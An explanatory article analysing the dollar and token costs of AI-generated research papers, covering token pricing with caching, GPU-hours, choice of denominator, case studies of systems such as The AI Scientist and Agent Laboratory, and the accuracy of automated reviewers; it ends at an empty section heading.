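# What AI-generated research papers cost in dollars and tokens

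## How the cost of an AI-written paper is counted

An end-to-end system is software that takes a research area or a seed topic and produces an idea, experiments and a finished manuscript, without human edits to the content. Such systems run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2024, their developers have reported what the papers cost. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites roughly $15 per paper for an early system called The AI Scientist, and 11.4 billion tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) for 100 papers produced by a later one, FARS. Reported costs range from about thirty cents to more than a thousand dollars per paper, partly because the systems differ and partly because people include different items in the total and divide it by different quantities.

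### What happens in a run

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) splits an autonomous run into six stages: planning, literature search, experiments, analysis, writing and self-review. The system starts with a question and a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can run code, and works alone until it submits a report or runs out of budget.

Planning is cheap because it mostly involves proposing and comparing ideas in short passages of text. Literature search costs more because papers are long. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a typical research-paper PDF at about 125,000 tokens, so reading one for the first time costs a dollar at the $8 per million tokens the company charges for its strongest public model. Experiments cost money in two ways: the model uses tokens to write and debug code, and the code runs on rented or owned graphics processors (GPUs). Some studies also pay human participants,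 as the system in *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) did after recruiting them online. Analysis, writing and self-review also use tokens, as the model reads result files, drafts sections and rereads its manuscript for errors.

No stage is consistently the most expensive. *Agent Laboratory* (2025), an early system, recorded the cost of each stage with three models that are now obsolete. With GPT-4o, writing the report accounted for $1.73 of the $2.33 total, and planning cost $0.03. With o1-preview, writing the report accounted for $9.58 of about $13. With o1-mini, preparing the data was the most expensive stage, at $3.03 of $7.51.

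### Tokens, and why most of them are old ones

A token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, so an 8,000-word manuscript is around 10,700 tokens. The strongest public models cost $40 per million tokens of output (text the model generates), so writing out the finished paper costs about 43 cents. Nearly all the money is spent on what the model reads and writes while working towards that final text.

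Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, explain the mechanism. A language model keeps nothing in mind between one call and the next. The scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools and memory, has to send the whole history again each time: the instructions, every file the model has opened, every result a command has returned. Providers soften this by storing text that the model has already processed and charging less when it comes round again. Tokens re-read in this way are cached tokens. The cost of one call then has four parts:

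C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O

R is the number of tokens read from the cache, W the number of new tokens written to it, U the number of new uncached input tokens, and O the number of output tokens. Each p is the price per token of the corresponding type. A run's token bill is the sum of C over all its calls, which can number in the thousands.

A model's list price is its published rate per token. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* both give main rates of $8 per million tokens of uncached input and $40 per million of output for the companies' top public models. Cached input costs $0.20 per million on Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.40 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Writing to the cache costs more than ordinary input. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the ordinary input rate for five minutes of storage and twice that rate for an hour. It also halves its rates for less urgent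 work that it can process in batches, and doubles them for a faster mode of Fable 5.2.

At twenty cents per million tokens for cache reads, once an agent (a model working in a loop with tools) has built up 100,000 tokens of history, every further step costs at least two cents, however trivial, and a thousand such steps cost $20. Park and colleagues found that cache reads made up 13% and 30% of the cost of the shortest sessions in their two collections of agent records, and 53% and 73% of the longest. Among sessions with similar amounts of text, those with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, reports that it used 1.66 billion input tokens and 3.8 million output tokens over eight days, a ratio of 437 to 1, with 97.1% of the input coming from the cache. An estimate of a paper's price based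 on its length will therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude.

### GPU-hours and the full formula

A GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour, and its price varies between papers. *AIProver* (2026) values an hour on an H100, a common data-center processor, at $6.88, Amazon's on-demand list price in September 2026. *NanoResearch* (2026) assumes $2.00 an hour in its comparison of research systems. It puts the cost of one system, AI Scientist-v2, at $6.04 per topic, made up of $3.75 for model calls and $2.29 for 1.15 GPU-hours. At Amazon's H100 rate, the same run would cost $11.66.

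With labor added, the cost of producing papers is:

cost = (tokens × price) + (GPU-hours × rental rate) + (human hours × wage)

The first term is the four-part sum above. Developers nearly always report it, often report the second term, and seldom report the third. Studies that pay participants or use laboratory materials need another term for those costs.

### Four things to divide by

A "cost per paper" depends on what the total cost is divided by, and there are at least four possible denominators. Cost per attempt divides by every run started. Cost per manuscript divides by the runs that produced a complete paper, whatever its quality. Cost per acceptable paper divides by the papers that meet a stated standard, such as a conference's acceptance threshold. It equals the cost per manuscript divided by the yield, which is the share of manuscripts that meet the standard. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025)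 does the same for models answering test problems, dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate, so a model that never succeeds has an infinite cost. Cost per researcher-hour replaced divides by the number of hours a competent person would need to produce work of the same quality.

An invented example shows how much these figures can differ. A laboratory starts 100 runs at Fable 5.2's list prices. Each run writes 2 million tokens to the cache at $10 per million, re-reads 100 million at $0.20 per million and generates half a million at $40 per million. Each of these three items costs $20, so the tokens for one run cost $60. Each run also uses 10 GPU-hours at $2 an hour, which adds $20. A researcher spends 40 hours on setup at $50 an hour. The total for all 100 runs, including setup, is $10,000.

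Eighty of the runs end in a manuscript, and eight of those manuscripts are good enough for the laboratory's target conference. A person would need 250 hours to produce a paper of that standard. Somebody has to read all eighty manuscripts to find the eight good ones. At two hours per manuscript, this takes 160 hours and adds $8,000 to the cost.

| Divide by | Number | Without checking ($10,000) | With checking ($18,000) |
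|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | $100 | $180 |
| Completed manuscripts | 80 | $125 | $225 |
| Acceptable papers | 8 | $1,250 | $2,250 |
| Researcher-hours replaced | 2,000 | $5 | $9 |

So the laboratory could accurately report token costs of $60 per run, a cost of $125 per paper, or a cost of $2,250 per paper. Most of the difference comes from the yield, the share of manuscripts that are good enough. If only two manuscripts had been good enough, the cost per acceptable paper would be four times as high, while the cost per manuscript would be unchanged. Yield is also the only number that doesn't appear on an invoice, since it depends on who judges the papers and how strictly.

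An hourly cost based on the last row of the table has to compare papers of the same quality. Dividing the $125 manuscript cost by 250 hours gives 50 cents an hour, but the $125 is for an average AI-written manuscript, while the 250 hours are for a person to write a good one. The calculation should use either the cost of an acceptable AI-written paper or the hours a person would need to write a paper as weak as the average AI-written manuscript.

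### List price against subscription price

The example assumed that the laboratory pays for each token, but many researchers pay a flat monthly fee for a subscription instead. Anthropic's subscriptions provide a weekly allowance of use, with no price per token. Automated work can also run on these plans. As of October 2026, programs that use Anthropic's models still counted toward subscribers' ordinary limits, according to the company's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026).

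A mathematics project shows how large the gap can be. In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) built a set of agents for autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical writing into code that a computer can check line by line. They ran the agents on the main theorems of seven existing papers. The project wrote no new papers, so its costs are not those of writing a research paper. But its records are unusually detailed, and long agent runs produce the same kinds of charges whatever they are for.

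The seven runs used about 11.0 million tokens of uncached input, 49.7 million of output and 14.7 billion of cache reads. At list prices they would have cost $13,681. The table splits that sum using the August 2026 rates for Claude Opus 4.8, the main model used. The split is approximate because two of the runs also used other models.

| Token type | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
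| Uncached input | 11.0 million | $5.00 | $55 |
| Output | 49.7 million | $25.00 | $1,243 |
| Cache reads | 14.7 billion | $0.50 | $7,350 |
| Cache writes | left out of the published token totals | $6.25 or $10.00 | about $5,030 (the remainder) |

Cache reads are over 99% of the published tokens and a little over half of the cost. Output is a third of one percent of the tokens and 9% of the cost. Cache writes are more than a third of the cost but are not included in the token totals. A token count is nearly useless for estimating cost without this breakdown. Multiplying the total of 14.8 billion tokens by the ordinary input price gives about $74,000, while counting only fresh input and output gives $1,300.

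The researchers paid about $1,200 for six months of a $200-a-month subscription, roughly an eleventh of the $13,681 list price. The discount varies between projects. On a set of 32 competition problems, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used about $150 worth of subscription for work that would have cost $939 at list prices, a factor of six. How much a subscriber saves depends on how much of the allowance they use, and the allowance is capped. *Idea2Prior* (2026), a study of tools that search for papers, warns against treating subscription prices as observed bills for single queries.

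For a research group deciding whether it can afford a project, $1,200 is the relevant number. List price is better for comparing systems or estimating the cost of thousands of papers, because it follows consumption and anyone can recompute it. A list-price figure needs a date because rates change. At Anthropic's rates for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, the same tokens would cost about $8,000, mostly because re-reading became cheaper. Duplicate log records also have to be removed before pricing. In one of the seven runs, the software stored 8,514 records for 3,804 distinct messages, and pricing all of them would have given $1,141 instead of $438.

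### What to ask of a reported figure

The total depends on whether failed runs are included, since providers charge for those too. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 programming tasks. The models generally used more tokens on the tasks that all of them failed than on the tasks that all of them solved, so leaving out failures removes some of the most expensive work. Repeated runs of one task could differ by up to 30 times in total tokens, so a figure from a single successful run may be far from the average.

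The cost of an AI-written paper depends on whether it includes the experiments. Wehr and colleagues report about $114 per study, excluding some $4,500 in payments to participants. Three studies used the same data, so splitting the payments equally brings each to about $1,600. A single study would have cost about $4,600. When experiments run on GPUs, they can outweigh the other costs by just as much. *MatHarness* (2026), a system for materials science, used about 970 GPU-hours, while its model calls cost at most a few tens of dollars.

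The cost of a paper also depends on whether it includes the time of the people who set up the system, monitored it and checked the results. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project in which the agent did the research, but a person spent one to two hours a day monitoring it during active phases and also stepped in on recorded occasions. The study does not claim that this was cheaper than a human researcher. In the autoformalization project, human experts checked that each formal statement matched its source, and for one paper a computer scientist worked with the system during the run. Neither the $13,681 nor the $1,200 includes their time.

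## Costs reported by the developers of the first systems

The figure of $15 per paper dates from August 2024, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released The AI Scientist. Sakana AI's announcement put the cost at about $15. The paper, *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), gives it as less than $15 in the summary and $10 to $15 in the results. Lu, Lu and colleagues divided the total cost of their runs by the number of papers produced, so the figure includes money spent on ideas that never became papers.

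### The template-based system

Each run started from a human-prepared template containing a small working experiment in code, a plotting script and the skeleton of a conference paper. The language model proposed about 50 variations on the experiment and scored each for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and discarded ideas that were too close to published work.

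For each remaining idea, a coding assistant called Aider edited the template and ran up to five experiments in sequence. When code crashed or ran over its time limit, Aider could try up to four more times to fix it. It then wrote the paper section by section from its notes, searched for references in up to 20 rounds, cut repetition and corrected typesetting errors. An automated reviewer scored the result on the ten-point scale used by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference whose accepted papers average about 6. Each review cost 25 to 50 cents.

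Lu and colleagues prepared templates in three areas of machine learning. The first was diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. These models usually produce images, but here they produced simple two-dimensional shapes, including a dinosaur. The second was small language models trained on Shakespeare and two other collections of text. The third was grokking, in which a network suddenly starts getting new examples right long after mastering its training examples.

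The developers ran four language models in all three areas, for a total of twelve runs. The table combines each model's three runs. The dollar totals are the developers' rounded figures, and the cost per paper is each total divided by the number of papers.

| Model | Ideas | Completed papers | Mean scores (diffusion, language, grokking) | Total cost | Cost per paper | Range across areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
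| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 154 | 83 | 3.82, 4.05, 3.44 | $750 | $9.04 | $6.58 to $12.50 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 45 | 3.70, 3.25, 2.92 | $900 | $20.00 | $18.75 to $23.08 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 90 | 3.32, 3.21, 3.13 | $30 | $0.33 | $0.28 to $0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 72 | 2.30, 2.31, 2.00 | $360 | $5.00 | $4.00 to $5.71 |
| All | 616 | 290 | | $2,040 | $7.03 | $0.28 to $23.08 |

No model's average falls between $10 and $15, although two of Claude Sonnet 3.5's three runs do. The often-quoted $15 is a reasonable approximation for Sonnet 3.5, which wrote the best papers, but not for the other three models.

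GPT-4o was expensive partly because it struggled with LaTeX, the typesetting language required for the papers. It completed experiments for 69 ideas but finished only 45 papers. If all 69 had become papers at no further cost, each would have cost about $13. DeepSeek Coder's papers cost about a sixtieth as much as GPT-4o's and scored about the same on average, though they were often missing sections and results.

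### Why it was so cheap

The totals that Lu and colleagues reported can't include renting processors at anything like market rates. The researchers called the cost of running the experiments negligible compared with the cost of model calls, but each run used eight H100 processors for about 12 hours, or 96 GPU-hours. A whole DeepSeek Coder run cost about $10, which would be about ten cents per GPU-hour even if the model calls had been free.

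The twelve runs took 1,152 GPU-hours, about four per completed paper. At the $2 an hour that *NanoResearch* assumes, those hours would have cost $2,304, more than all the model calls together, and the average paper would have cost $15 instead of $7. At Amazon's 2026 list price of $6.88 an hour, the average paper would have cost $34. These estimates are high because the experiments used only part of the processors' capacity and would probably have taken about as long on cheaper hardware. Still, compute was a minor cost mainly because the developers already had the machines.

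The templates also saved money because the system never had to find a dataset, build a working experiment from scratch or decide what to measure. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), who built the second version, listed having to write a new template by hand for every topic among the first version's main limitations. The $15 figure excludes this work. Each template was used for almost 100 papers, so an eight-hour day spent writing one, at $50 an hour, would have added about $4 to the cost of each paper. The same day would add $400 to the cost of a single paper on a new topic.

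The experiments were tiny. Training a small language model on Shakespeare takes a few minutes, and the system ran only five experiments per idea. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that the results therefore often lacked the rigor and depth of an ordinary conference paper. With so few experiments, the system could seldom fairly compare models of different sizes or running times, which often led to misleading conclusions.

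Lu and colleagues closely examined one of the better papers, an 11-page study of diffusion models written by Claude Sonnet 3.5. Its main numbers matched the experimental logs, and its new method did improve some results. But one part of the new network didn't do what the paper described. The paper also named the wrong processors, cited only nine sources and presented an increase in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". The automated reviewer gave it a 5 and recommended rejection. Lu and colleagues compared the work to that of an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not fully understand why it works. They advised readers to treat the system's papers as hints of promising ideas and to check the code before trusting any result.

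The cost per acceptable paper was much higher than $15, even by the developers' own automated standard. Only one of the twelve runs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 on diffusion, produced any papers that scored 6. If it produced one, that paper cost $250 counting that run alone, or $2,040 counting all twelve. If it produced three, each cost $680 counting all twelve runs.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) lists what appear to be the same twelve runs, at the same costs, but with scores from a newer automated reviewer. The average score for Claude's diffusion papers falls from 3.82 to 2.97, and the best paper in any run scores 5. If the bar is 6, no paper passes under this reviewer, so the cost per acceptable paper is infinite.

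### The template-free version

The second version, which Sakana AI released in April 2025 and described in *Nature* in March 2026, writes its own starting code. The blogger lovkush objected in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?* that it still takes human-written code as input when it generates ideas. But that code suits a wide range of questions, whereas each template in the first version was a complete experiment on one topic.

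The new system divides its experiments into four stages. In the first, it writes code until a simple version runs. In the second, it tunes settings such as the learning rate until training is stable on at least two datasets. In the third, it carries out the research plan. In the fourth, it runs ablation studies, which remove or change parts of the method to find out which ones matter. The last two stages stop only when they have used up their budget, so the price of a paper depends partly on the budget the user sets.

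Within each stage, the system searches a tree of experiments. Each node is one experiment, with its code, results and plots. The system marks a node as buggy if the code crashes or if a model that can read images finds problems in the plots. It then picks several nodes at a time and writes a successor to each, which repairs a buggy node or refines a working one. The successors run in parallel. At the end of the stage, a language model chooses the best node as the starting point for the next stage.

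This takes many more experiments. The developers submitted papers to a conference workshop, where one passed peer review. They allowed each paper 57 nodes, with 21 in the first stage and 12 in each of the others. Each node could run for up to an hour, and a whole paper for up to 15 hours. If every node had used one GPU for the full hour, the compute would have cost $114 at $2 per GPU-hour. Actual use can be far lower. The system needed 1.15 GPU-hours per topic in *NanoResearch*'s later comparison.

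The usual estimate for model calls comes from second-hand sources. SourcePulse's *AI-Scientist-v2 by SakanaAI*, a summary of the released software, puts the cost of experiments at $15 to $20 per run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A blog post, *AI Scientist-v2*, gives the same range and adds about $5 for writing the paper and a few dollars for generating ideas. The total is roughly $25 per run, excluding any charge for processors.

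A paper worth submitting costs more than a single run. To get three papers for the workshop, Yamada and colleagues started with 161 ideas, made 30 attempts at the experiments and produced 37 drafts. For one of the three, people chose the best of 24 drafts. At $15 to $20 per attempt and $5 per draft, the three papers would have cost between $635 and $785, or about $210 to $260 each. This is an estimate, since some attempts probably stopped early, and it leaves out the time the researchers spent selecting ideas, checking code and reading drafts. They did not edit the papers, but without their selection the system would have had to finish many more, which would have raised the total cost.

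### Newer models and more search

Yamada and colleagues also tested whether papers improve with better models and larger searches. For the first test, they ran the system with eleven models, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to models from mid-2025 such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores from their automated reviewer rose with the models' release dates, a highly significant correlation. On average, papers by the newest models scored close to the borderline for a workshop.

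Sakana AI found that newer models write higher-scoring papers and calls this a scaling law, but the samples are small. Each model wrote six papers in the template-free version, two on each of three ideas, and three papers in the template-based version. Models with different release dates also differ in other ways, including how much text they generate and what they cost to run, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came without higher running costs.

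The second test used only Claude Sonnet 4, with 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes in the last two stages. Scores rose with the number of nodes. Each setting again had six papers on three ideas, and the reviewer scored each paper five times. The developers treated these scores as 30 samples per setting, but repeated reviews of one paper are little help in predicting how the next paper will turn out, so the result is less certain than it would be with 30 separate papers.

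More search makes each manuscript more expensive. It lowers the cost per acceptable paper only if the share of acceptable papers grows proportionally more than the cost of each manuscript. Suppose that going from 16 to 32 nodes raises the total cost of a paper from $20 to $32. The share of acceptable papers would then have to rise by more than 60%, for example from 10% to over 16%. We can't infer such a rise from higher average scores, because most of the improvement could be among papers that are still unacceptable.

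### Agent Laboratory

*Agent Laboratory*, a January 2025 paper from the chipmaker AMD and Johns Hopkins University, reported much lower costs. A person supplies the research idea and some notes, so the system isn't quite end-to-end in the sense used here. Language models acting as a doctoral student, a postdoc and engineers then review the literature, plan the work, write and run the code, and draft the report.

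A paper cost $2.33 with GPT-4o, $7.51 with o1-mini and $13.10 with o1-preview. Writing the report accounted for about three quarters of the cost with GPT-4o and o1-preview. In this stage, the program builds a skeleton of the paper and searches for more literature while it fills in the sections. It then edits the text repeatedly, checks that each version compiles and has a language model review the result.

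*Agent Laboratory* reports an 84% saving over earlier autonomous methods, which roughly matches the difference between its cost of $2.33 per paper and The AI Scientist's $15. But The AI Scientist's costs included generating 50 ideas per run, many of which it abandoned, whereas Agent Laboratory starts from an idea that someone has already chosen. The saving also shrinks to 13% when Agent Laboratory uses o1-preview instead of GPT-4o.

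Readers preferred the papers written with the more expensive models. They rated o1-preview's papers the most useful, o1-mini's the best for experimental quality, and GPT-4o's the lowest on every measure. The system's best-known cost, $2.33 per paper, is for GPT-4o. Changing only the model raised the cost more than fivefold.

Automated reviewers gave the better papers an average of 6.1 out of 10 on a NeurIPS-style form, while human reviewers gave them 3.8. If acceptance requires a 6, the automated scores suggest that a typical paper is acceptable, so an acceptable paper costs little more than one manuscript. The human scores put the typical paper far below that threshold, so an acceptable one could cost many times as much. Feedback from people at each stage raised the overall scores, but the price of those papers should include the people's time.

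### Prompt-to-Paper

*Prompt-to-Paper* (Kamran, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest and most recent price among these systems, about 31 cents per manuscript. Its system writes papers in bioinformatics, the computational study of biological data. It collects 60 to 100 related papers, extracts their main claims and looks for disagreements between them. A coding agent runs an experiment, and the system writes the paper around the results. It then revises the text for up to 60 rounds by default. Every tenth round, it looks for a gap in the evidence, extends the experiment and rewrites the whole paper.

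So much revision would be expensive with a leading model, but this system uses only models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A stronger model plans and evaluates the work, and a faster one writes most of the text and code. The choice of model probably accounts for most of the low price. In the 2024 AI Scientist runs, DeepSeek Coder cost $10 and GPT-4o cost $300 for the same templates and number of ideas. The DeepSeek papers from those runs cost 28 to 43 cents each. The 2026 price of 31 cents is within that range, but it now buys more reading, experimentation and revision.

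The experiments are also cheap because they can run on an ordinary computer. They compute distances between short genetic or protein sequences already written into the code and run statistical tests, all within a one-hour limit. A paper on training neural networks would need GPUs, and two hours of GPU time at $2 an hour would raise its cost from 31 cents to $4.31.

People also do part of the work in advance. They give the coding agent a detailed description of the problem, along with the reference data and all the steps of the method. At $50 an hour, 31 cents pays for 22 seconds of someone's time, so the figure can't include writing that description or checking whether the finished paper is right.

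Kamran and colleagues tested the system on five topics, and all five runs produced a complete paper. Revision raised the papers' quality scores by an average of 18 points out of 100. But some increase was almost guaranteed, because the scores come largely from the same DeepSeek model that rewrites the papers, and the system keeps ordinary revisions only if they improve the score. The best outside evidence is the scores from a single human reviewer, who gave the five papers an average of 7.0 out of 10. These scores are hard to compare with the 3.8 average that human reviewers gave Agent Laboratory's papers, because the reviewers, subjects and standards were all different. One person's scores for five papers, without a journal's or conference's threshold to compare them with, are too little evidence to estimate the share of papers that would be acceptable or the cost of each acceptable paper.

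## Scores from automated reviewers and results of blind peer review

The cost of an acceptable paper depends on who or what judges it. Developers usually use an automated reviewer because it is fast and costs less than a dollar per paper. A few have also sent papers to human reviewers who didn't know which ones were AI-generated.

### How The AI Scientist's reviewer works

Yamada and colleagues built their reviewer on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The model reads text extracted from the manuscript, along with the NeurIPS instructions for reviewers. It lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, and recommends acceptance or rejection. It does this five times with the same prompt. It then acts as an area chair, the person who weighs a paper's reviews at a conference, and merges the five reviews into a meta-review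 with a final decision. The model never searches the literature or opens the code, so it can't verify whether the experiments happened as described.

The developers compared the automated reviewer's decisions with the real ones at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which might have been in the model's training data, and a set from 2025 that was too recent to have been included. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepted and the share of rejected papers that it rejected. The reviewer scored 0.69 on the older papers and 0.66 on those from 2025, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

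The human figure, also 0.66, comes from an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021. The organizers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of 206 papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only 99. Of 558 that one rejected, the other rejected 462. The automated reviewer matches this noisy human standard on average, but makes very different mistakes. The last row of the table is for a different automated reviewer, from Stanford University.

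| Reviewer | Accepts, of accepted papers | Accepts, of rejected papers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 0.66 |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 83% | 45% | 0.69 |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer, 2025 papers | 83% | 52% | 0.66 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer, ICLR 2025 papers | 76% | 52% | 0.62 |

A reviewer that accepts half of all rejected papers is a poor measure of how many acceptable papers a system produces. Suppose a system writes 100 manuscripts for $2,000 and five are acceptable. The AI Scientist's reviewer would accept about four of the five and about 49 of the other 95. The system's developers would then report a cost of $37 per acceptable paper, when the true cost is $400.

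In principle, they could correct for this. Let y be the true yield, p the share of manuscripts that the reviewer accepts, a the share of good papers it accepts and b the share of bad ones. Then

p = a × y + b × (1 − y), so y = (p − b) / (a − b)

With the 2025 figures, a is 0.83 and b is 0.52, so a system whose papers pass 52% of the time might have a yield of zero. The correction also assumes that the reviewer is no easier to fool with an AI-written paper than with a rejected human one, and checking this requires human judgments of the AI-written papers.

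The share of papers that pass also depends heavily on the prompt. In a smaller test, Yamada and colleagues added an instruction to accept when uncertain, and the reviewer accepted 88% of rejected papers instead of 45%. With an instruction to reject when uncertain, it accepted 18%, while balanced accuracy hardly changed, from 0.72 to 0.73. Changing the model had an even larger effect. GPT-4o accepted 3% of the rejected papers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74%. Two developers with equally accurate reviewers could therefore report very different yields for the same manuscripts.

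Even the measured accuracy may be slightly too high, because the accepted papers in the test were final versions that their authors had polished after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions.

### The Stanford reviewer on 200 human papers

Several 2026 studies score papers with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer instead, which also reads only the manuscript and uses ICLR's ten-point scale. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 accepted and 100 rejected ICLR 2025 submissions. The accepted papers averaged 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. Human reviewers' averages for the same papers were 6.54 and 5.02, a gap of 1.52 points.

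Part of the gap in human scores between accepted and rejected papers is built in, because the conference based its decisions largely on those scores. The automated reviewer's scores had standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.75 within the two groups, more than twice the gap between them, so a narrow range of scores doesn't explain the narrow gap. If its scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen accepted paper outscores a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time.

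This matters for any claim that a system's papers score higher than accepted human papers. On the same assumption, a human submission that scored exactly the accepted average of 5.59 would have had about a 39% chance of acceptance, only slightly above ICLR's overall acceptance rate of 32%. Averaging over many papers reduces random error, so a group's average is more reliable than a single paper's score. But it doesn't remove bias, and an automated reviewer that rewards fluent writing and plausible arguments will still favor papers by language models when many scores are averaged.

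Zhang and colleagues found signs of such bias. In their experiments, the best agent's papers scored slightly higher on average than a typical human submission. However, none of the agents' 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference, and scores fell when reviewers could inspect the code and logs.

The measured acceptance rate also varies about twentyfold with the choice of cut-off. The Stanford reviewer gives no accept-or-reject decision, so Zhang and colleagues read each review and judged which way it leaned. They counted as accepted 22% of 102 papers from FARS, the system that produced 100 papers with 11.4 billion tokens. Only one of the 102 reached the usual threshold of 6, and *FARS* (2026) reports a similar 1.8% for 165 papers. That threshold is arguably too strict for this reviewer, since only about a quarter of accepted human-written papers would reach it if their scores follow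 a bell curve.

Automated scores are more useful for comparing versions of one system, where the writing style and the reviewer stay the same. They can also identify very weak papers cheaply. Using them to estimate yield requires calibrating them against human decisions on the same kind of paper.

### The workshop experiment at ICLR 2025

In 2025, Sakana AI and its partners submitted three papers by the template-free AI Scientist for peer review at an ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". The workshop invited work on the limits of deep learning, including methods that had failed. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with lower standards. This one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The conference's leaders and the workshop's organizers agreed to the experiment, and a university ethics board approved it. The reviewers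 knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organizers told Yamada and colleagues that they would very likely have accepted it. The developers withdrew it because the field had no agreed rules for publishing fully automated research, and they had planned to do the same with any successful paper. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

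The successful paper reports a negative result about LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The system proposed penalizing large changes between successive steps to help the network combine familiar parts in new ways. It trained networks on made-up arithmetic expressions, with and without the penalty. The penalty didn't improve performance and sometimes made it worse. The paper suited a workshop on disappointing results, and the reviewers liked its analysis of why the idea had failed.

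The developers then examined the paper and its code more closely than the reviewers could. About 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, a serious flaw in a study of how networks handle new examples. The paper credited the invention of the LSTM to the wrong researchers. It also did not make clear that the penalty acted on the representation of the input rather than on the network's internal state, and the reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described it as acting on the internal state. A reviewer who gave it a 6 chose a confidence level of 2, which on the workshop's form means the reviewer quite likely missed central parts of the paper.

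The developers judged this paper good enough for a workshop, but none of the three good enough for the main conference. Three submissions are too few to estimate a success rate. If each had the workshop's average 70% chance, there would still be about a 22% chance that at most one succeeded. The papers could therefore be as good as the typical submission or much worse.

The automated reviewer did less well here than its average accuracy would suggest. With its ordinary prompt, it rated all three papers below the bar for a conference. The developers agreed with that judgment, but it didn't identify the paper that succeeded. The reviewer accepted that paper and rejected the other two only after Yamada and colleagues adapted the prompt to workshop standards.

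### What the one success cost

People filtered the system's output three times before submission. They first picked ideas that suited the workshop and looked feasible. They then discarded experiments whose code failed or didn't test the idea, and finally checked the drafts for broken citations, missing figures and other faults. The supplement to the paper by Yamada and colleagues gives the numbers.

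| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Drafts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for LSTMs | 25, shared with the next row | 8 | 24 | Would have been accepted |
| Noisy labels | 25, shared with the row above | 6 | 7 | Below the bar |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the bar |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 | 1 of 3 |

*AI Scientist-v2* reports costs of $15 to $20 per attempt and $5 per draft. At those rates, the attempts and drafts for the successful paper cost $240 to $280. The other two papers were part of the same effort, so one success cost $635 to $785 in total. That is about 25 to 30 times the cost of a single run, which is about $25 including its ideas and draft.

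Checking the system's output also cost money. *The AI Scientist-v2*, the developers' summary for the same workshop, reports that verifying AI output takes a lot of time. At $50 an hour, a researcher who spent half an hour on each of the 37 drafts would add $925, more than the system's entire bill. Reading 161 ideas and checking the code from 30 attempts would add more.

Without the filtering, one attempt and one draft for each of the 161 ideas would have cost between $3,220 and $4,025. That might not have produced an acceptable paper, because the successful one was the best of 24 drafts. Someone would also have had to pick out the successful paper, or the workshop's reviewers would have received 161 papers instead of three. None of the papers was acceptable for the main conference, so a cost per acceptable paper can't be calculated for that standard.

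### Carl, Zochi and Agents4Science

Two companies ran similar experiments around the same time, with more human help. Autoscience submitted papers by its system Carl to a track for very short papers, which had lower standards than an ordinary workshop. According to Yamada and colleagues, people wrote the sections on related work and edited several others, and each paper's reviewers on average still recommended rejection. Intology described the work of its system Zochi as a collaboration between people and AI. People steered the experiments and made the figures by hand. These descriptions come from a competitor with an interest in showing its own system was more autonomous. If they are right, the cost of a Carl or Zochi paper has to include skilled labor. At $50 an hour, that labor would exceed a $25 model bill after 30 minutes.

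Agents4Science 2025 was the first venue dedicated to AI-generated research, so acceptance there didn't mean that a paper had outcompeted human work. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) scored four papers accepted there with the Stanford reviewer. They averaged 3.8, and none passed. Two papers by Zochi averaged 2.9, and three by the template-free AI Scientist averaged 2.5. Those three are probably the workshop submissions. If so, the reviewer barely distinguished the successful one from the other two, since the three scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2.

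### ScientistTwo

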